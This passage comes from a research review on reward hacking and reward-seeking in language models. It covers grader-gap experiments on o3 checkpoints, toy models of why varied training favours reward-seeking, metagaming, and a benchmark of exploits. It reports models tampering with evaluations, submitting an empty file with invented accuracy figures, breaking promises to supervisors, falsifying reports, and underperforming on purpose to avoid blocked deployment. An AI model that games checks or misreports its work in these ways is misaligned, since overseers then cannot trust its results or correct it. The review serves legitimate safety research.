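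In both tasks, the simple rule worked well, and the failures that came with longer reasoning were more complex. This is the opposite of what happened with exact search in translation. The evidence about optimization pressure is only indirect, because the models were not maximizing a flawed score while they reasoned. They may have learned in training that long problems usually need elaborate solutions. Results from OpenAI's o3 give this explanation some support, since the model often failed on trivial questions worded like famous probability puzzles and did better when extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize.

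In some experiments, Gema and colleagues requested different amounts of reasoning. In others, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Accuracy often declined more steeply with length in the second kind. On the counting task with five distractions in the prompt, for example, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent. But some of that decline may not be an effect of length, because a model that is already confused may write a longer answer. The experiments that requested different amounts of reasoning therefore give stronger evidence of cause and effect.

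Longer reasoning also seems to cause different failures than larger models do. Gema and colleagues tested longer reasoning on tasks from an earlier competition on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and found that it hardly reduced accuracy.

### More search or a wider repertoire

An optimizer's current outputs predict its later failures better when we strengthen it by increasing N in best-of-N sampling than when we use a more capable policy. Best-of-N can return only answers that the original policy already produces, so someone with enough samples can see what a larger N will select. A more capable policy may often produce answers that the original one almost never did.

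Suppose a policy produces a high-scoring exploit in one of every 10,000 answers. The chance of finding it is 0.16 percent with 16 samples and 63 percent with 10,000. If a more capable policy produces the same exploit in 5 percent of its answers, 16 samples are enough to find it 56 percent of the time. More search and a more capable policy can therefore lead to the same failure. A large sample from the first policy would reveal the effect of more search, but not that a new policy will produce the exploit 500 times as often.

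This difference may explain why Gao and colleagues could extend their best-of-N curve from 1,000 samples to 60,000, while the shifts Pan and colleagues observed came with little warning. Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of strength, because each update changes which answers the policy is likely to produce next. An initially rare exploit can therefore become common, as in the experiments with fallible judges, where a second exploit displaced the first.

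Neither searching more nor having a wider range of strategies consistently leads an optimizer to simpler or more complex features. With more search, the result depends on which outputs have the most extreme scores, and these tend to be simple when the score is likelihood. With a wider range of strategies, the result also depends on what the weaker optimizer could not do, which might be an intricate strategy or a simple one it had failed to discover. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of search and the size of the policy, but they recorded only scores. Labeling the flaws in the selected answers at each setting would show whether the two kinds of strength lead optimizers to exploit different features.

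## Observations of frontier language models

Frontier language models can learn to work out what the grader rewards and then do it, a strategy that most of the smaller experiments did not examine. During one large training run at OpenAI, a model's behavior came to depend more on what it believed about its grader. Thinking about the grader complicates the question of whether optimization exploits simple directions first, because it is a roundabout way to succeed at one task but can replace a long list of separate tricks across thousands of tasks.

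### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this strategy, known as reward-seeking, in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training). In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint from late in training reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

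Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped is hacking, but it may do so out of habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker may do honest work whenever it expects honest work to score best. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that shares the developer's aims, and the developer can't distinguish the two by their training scores.

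A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the difference, but not reliably. On evaluations for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30 to 32 percent. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and recording how much its behavior changed.

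### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat an invented fact as true. They did this instead of stating the fact in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim there or treat it as a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, it recognized the prompt as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

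Giving a model one invented belief about its grader is not enough to measure reward-seeking. Suppose a model reads documents saying that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like them, or it may be using them simply because the documents mentioned them.

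The method therefore uses two copies of the same model. One reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other reads the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the grader gap as

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them).

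If the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model influenced by neither preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. Both copies are given text about comprehensions and loops, so the effect of familiarity with either should largely cancel out.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favored the authority it had learned to please. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. The average gap was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 points for the unmodified model. A hacking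 version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which was consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

The gpt-oss-120b result suggests that learning to hack can make a model more responsive to graders in general, since the evaluation concerned coding style, which is unrelated to cheating on tests. Narrow training had a broad effect, as it does in emergent misalignment.

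### How o3 changed during training

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three coding-style choices on 14 coding evaluations. Averaged over all the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. As a control, the researchers also tested conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. Those gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the growth in the grader's favor can't be explained just by the late checkpoints being better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone.

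Another experiment made honesty conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish a coding task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

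| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. The opposite belief made it far more honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty. The evidence for reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies, which was much larger late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

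These results make it harder to forecast exploits from a model's past behavior. The two late copies went through the same reinforcement learning, but documents alone produced a 78-point difference between them. Exposure, which predicted the first exploit well in small models, depends on how often the starting policy produces a flawed answer. In a reward-seeker, that rate could change as soon as the model learns something new about its grader. The model might then adopt a loophole it had never used, and a complex loophole could spread as fast as a simple one if the model already had the skill to use it.

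The trend in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the trend needs longer or more varied training than Olmo 3 received, but neither study tested that.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found a related change in o3's written reasoning. During the same kind of capabilities training, the model did more "metagaming", the paper's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The increase appeared both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning did not explain it, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its environment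 for a grader more often.

As reasoning about the grader spread, successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, as far as OpenAI could observe. This reasoning may have been rewarded mostly because it helped the model meet unstated requirements of the task, although the study did not test this.

### Why variety can favor a general strategy

Whether reward-seeking is simple, in the sense of having a short description, depends on how many environments one counts. Suppose a network needs 2,000 bits to store the habit of working out what a grader rewards, and 100 bits to store a trick that satisfies one particular grader. The trick is much simpler for one environment, but the general habit has the shorter description when more than 20 environments each need their own trick. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects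 among motives, similarly argues that a general motive may need fewer parameters because it can produce high-scoring behavior in every context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also calls reward-seeking a simple goal that involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

A short description doesn't guarantee that training will find the strategy. The starting model must sometimes use it, and it must earn more than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a development team used these two quantities to predict changes during reinforcement learning. If π is the share of answers that show a behavior and L is the logarithm of its odds, then

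dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where g is the behavior's reward advantage in standard deviations and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behavior found in 10 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.5 starts out about 2.3 times as fast as one found in 1 percent with an advantage of 2. The team fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict gains on several components of the reward.

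The equation has no separate term for simplicity. It is similar to the exposure rule, and the fact that a developer used it in its own training suggests that the rule also applies beyond small models with seeded exploits. But the equation treats each behavior separately, so it can't describe a strategy that gains from practice on many different tasks.

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, adds that possibility in a toy model. Each attempt at a task either uses reward-seeking reasoning or relies on local skill, and three quantities govern which one spreads:

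- The skill gap is how much better the model initially does when it reasons about reward.
- Learnability is how fast each kind of skill improves with use.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment helps in another.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that local skill doesn't close in time, or by starting level and improving faster. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so an early lead tends to grow. But if local skill improves quickly enough, reward-seeking dies out despite its early advantage, because both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

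Adding similar environments leaves the form of the equations unchanged but raises the effective learnabilities. For example, suppose a local skill improves at a rate of 10 and doesn't transfer, while reward-seeking skill improves at a rate of 1 and gains another 0.1 from each additional environment. If one ignores how often the model uses each approach, the rates with N environments are

local skill: 10

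reward-seeking: 1 + 0.1 · (N − 1).

With one environment, local skill improves ten times as fast. The rates are equal at 91 environments, and beyond that reward-seeking improves faster.

The post also includes a calculation of how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If making it 100 times rarer multiplied the required number by 10, making it 10,000 times rarer would multiply it by 100. A low initial rate of reward-seeking would therefore offer limited protection to a developer who keeps adding environments. In simulations where environments differed, the pattern persisted as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

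In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

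If computing power is fixed at 10,000 updates, for example, training on 10 environments gives each one 1,000 updates, while training on 1,000 environments gives each one only 10. With 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them therefore gets a hundredth of the practice, but all 10,000 updates can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

Reward-seeking could also spread through the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe, because thoughts about graders can become more common even if no grader favors them.

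The o3 results are consistent with these predictions but don't test them, because the checkpoints differ in training time and nobody varied the number of environments separately. To test the predictions directly, researchers could train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, and compare their grader gaps.

### Costs, shared skills and unexplored strategies

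Reasoning about a grader takes effort that following a habit doesn't. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that its toy model leaves out this effort. If a language model still has to master each task to satisfy the grader, reward-seeking adds a step without removing any work, and training might do better to improve the skill for that task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a preference for speed could favor context-specific habits for the same reason. *Physics of RL* sets aside penalties on long reasoning when it assumes that reward-seeking always does well in training.

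A model gains little from reasoning about what the grader will reward when a task is easy or familiar, such as an arithmetic problem similar to thousands it has already solved. The extra reasoning may be worthwhile in an unfamiliar environment with vague instructions. A model could therefore be a reward-seeker in some settings and rely on habits in others, which is why Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a set of inputs.

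Another objection is that many honest skills also transfer. Arithmetic helps in every environment that involves numbers, and it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. In the example with rates of 10 and 1, suppose each additional environment increases both rates by a tenth of their original values. The rates become 10 + (N − 1) and 1 + 0.1 · (N − 1), so local skill stays ten times as fast for any number of environments. Varied training would still favor general strategies, but careful reasoning or following instructions might benefit more than reward-seeking. The toy model also assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at the same task. *Physics of RL* calls this assumption unrealistic and suggests that dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

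Counting environments may also overstate how varied training is. A developer might use thousands of tasks but score all of them with a few kinds of grader, such as software tests and one reward model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that one motive for each kind of grader might then be enough. By the earlier count of bits, three such motives would take 300 bits, far fewer than the general habit. The essay's main counterargument is that the model has no ready habit for a new environment, so training there reinforces whichever general motive already leads it to the right action.

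Finally, training can't reinforce behavior that a model never tries. According to the same essay, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering hacks that would have earned more reward. Even if reward-seeking has a short description and transfers well, training would not reinforce it if the starting model never reasoned about graders. Models trained on text that discusses reinforcement learning are unlikely to never reason about graders.

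### Reasoning that training may hide

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its internal activations, may make the model better at avoiding detection. Developers would run this risk if they tried to stop a model from reasoning about its grader by penalizing that reasoning.

If training penalizes every shortcut that a model mentions in its reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it would preserve whatever reward the shortcut earns. The result would resemble bias substitution, in that the flaw would be hidden instead of removed.

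Training that targets behavior can also leave it unclear whether a model's reasoning has changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the version that OpenAI released after alignment training. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for being honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another test, where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

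### Were the exploits simple?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides more direct evidence about which exploits finished models use. Kunvar Thaman built it by giving 13 models access to a computer and asking them to do jobs such as analyzing logs and speeding up programs. He used hidden checks to test whether the results were correct, and a separate set of rules to search the record of each run for exploits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exploit rates may not apply to current models.

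DeepSeek-V3 exploited the environment in 0.6 percent of evaluations and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Both were trained from the same pretrained model, V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning raised the rate, but V3's supervised training might also have suppressed exploits. Thaman therefore treats the comparison as observational.

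The overall difference is too large to be due to chance. The breakdown by task type is less trustworthy. It lists V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, but the stated sample sizes allow fewer than 100 evaluations per type, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1 percent.

Many of the exploits were simpler than the intended solutions. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which took about eight tool calls. An o3 run instead found a file that already contained the identifiers and copied them in two calls. In another run, a model considered changing how a speed test counted its iterations and described this as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

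One exploit took more inference than copying an answer from a file, though less work than doing the assigned task. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the code that checked submissions, noticed that the code never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures that were plausible given the mix of classes in the data.

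The kinds of exploit differed between models that exploited rarely and those that did so often:

| Models | Exploit rate | Most common exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o | 0.6–0.9% | Reading leaked information |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9–4.6% | Mixed |
| o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 6.8–13.9% | Skipping required steps, often also tampering with the evaluation |

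If leaked information is the easiest exploit, this pattern fits the view that models start with simple exploits and add more complex ones under stronger training. But the table compares different models at the end of training, not one model over time. The most common exploit at the end may have displaced an earlier one, as happened in the experiments with fallible judges.

Longer assignments led to more exploits, with a sharp rise at five linked steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the model could not check, which may have made an honest attempt less likely. Longer chains also give a model more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a gradual rise. With a constant 1 percent chance at each step, the share of chains containing an exploit would grow from 1 percent at one step to 4.9 percent at five.

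Thaman then closed many of the loopholes by hiding files, protecting the evaluation code and checking each step. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of evaluations, and the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed. The models did not switch to other exploits in large numbers. But they had already finished training, so training could not reinforce exploiting the remaining loopholes. The result is therefore weak evidence against bias substitution during training.

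### What large runs leave unrecorded

To test whether the simplest exploit comes first, researchers need to know which exploits a model could have used and when it first used each one. Observations of large runs rarely show either. Thaman did not add loopholes on purpose, so the available exploits were not matched for difficulty or reward. Højmark and colleagues controlled what the model believed, but not the thousands of rewards that had already shaped it. A model that uses a complex exploit may have skipped a simple one, or the environment may not have contained a simple one.

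Researchers also have very few runs to compare, because training a frontier model is too expensive to repeat many times with different random seeds. Small experiments show how much the seed can matter. The o3 checkpoints all come from one training run, so testing them on more evaluations measures that run more precisely but does not show how another run would turn out.

Developers also choose which failures to disclose, and Højmark and colleagues label the transcripts they print as cherry-picked. This selection could make exploits look simpler or more complex than they usually are. Simple exploits are easier to notice, which would make them more common in public reports than in training. But a developer who notices a simple exploit can fix it within hours and never write about it, which would make stranger exploits overrepresented in reports.
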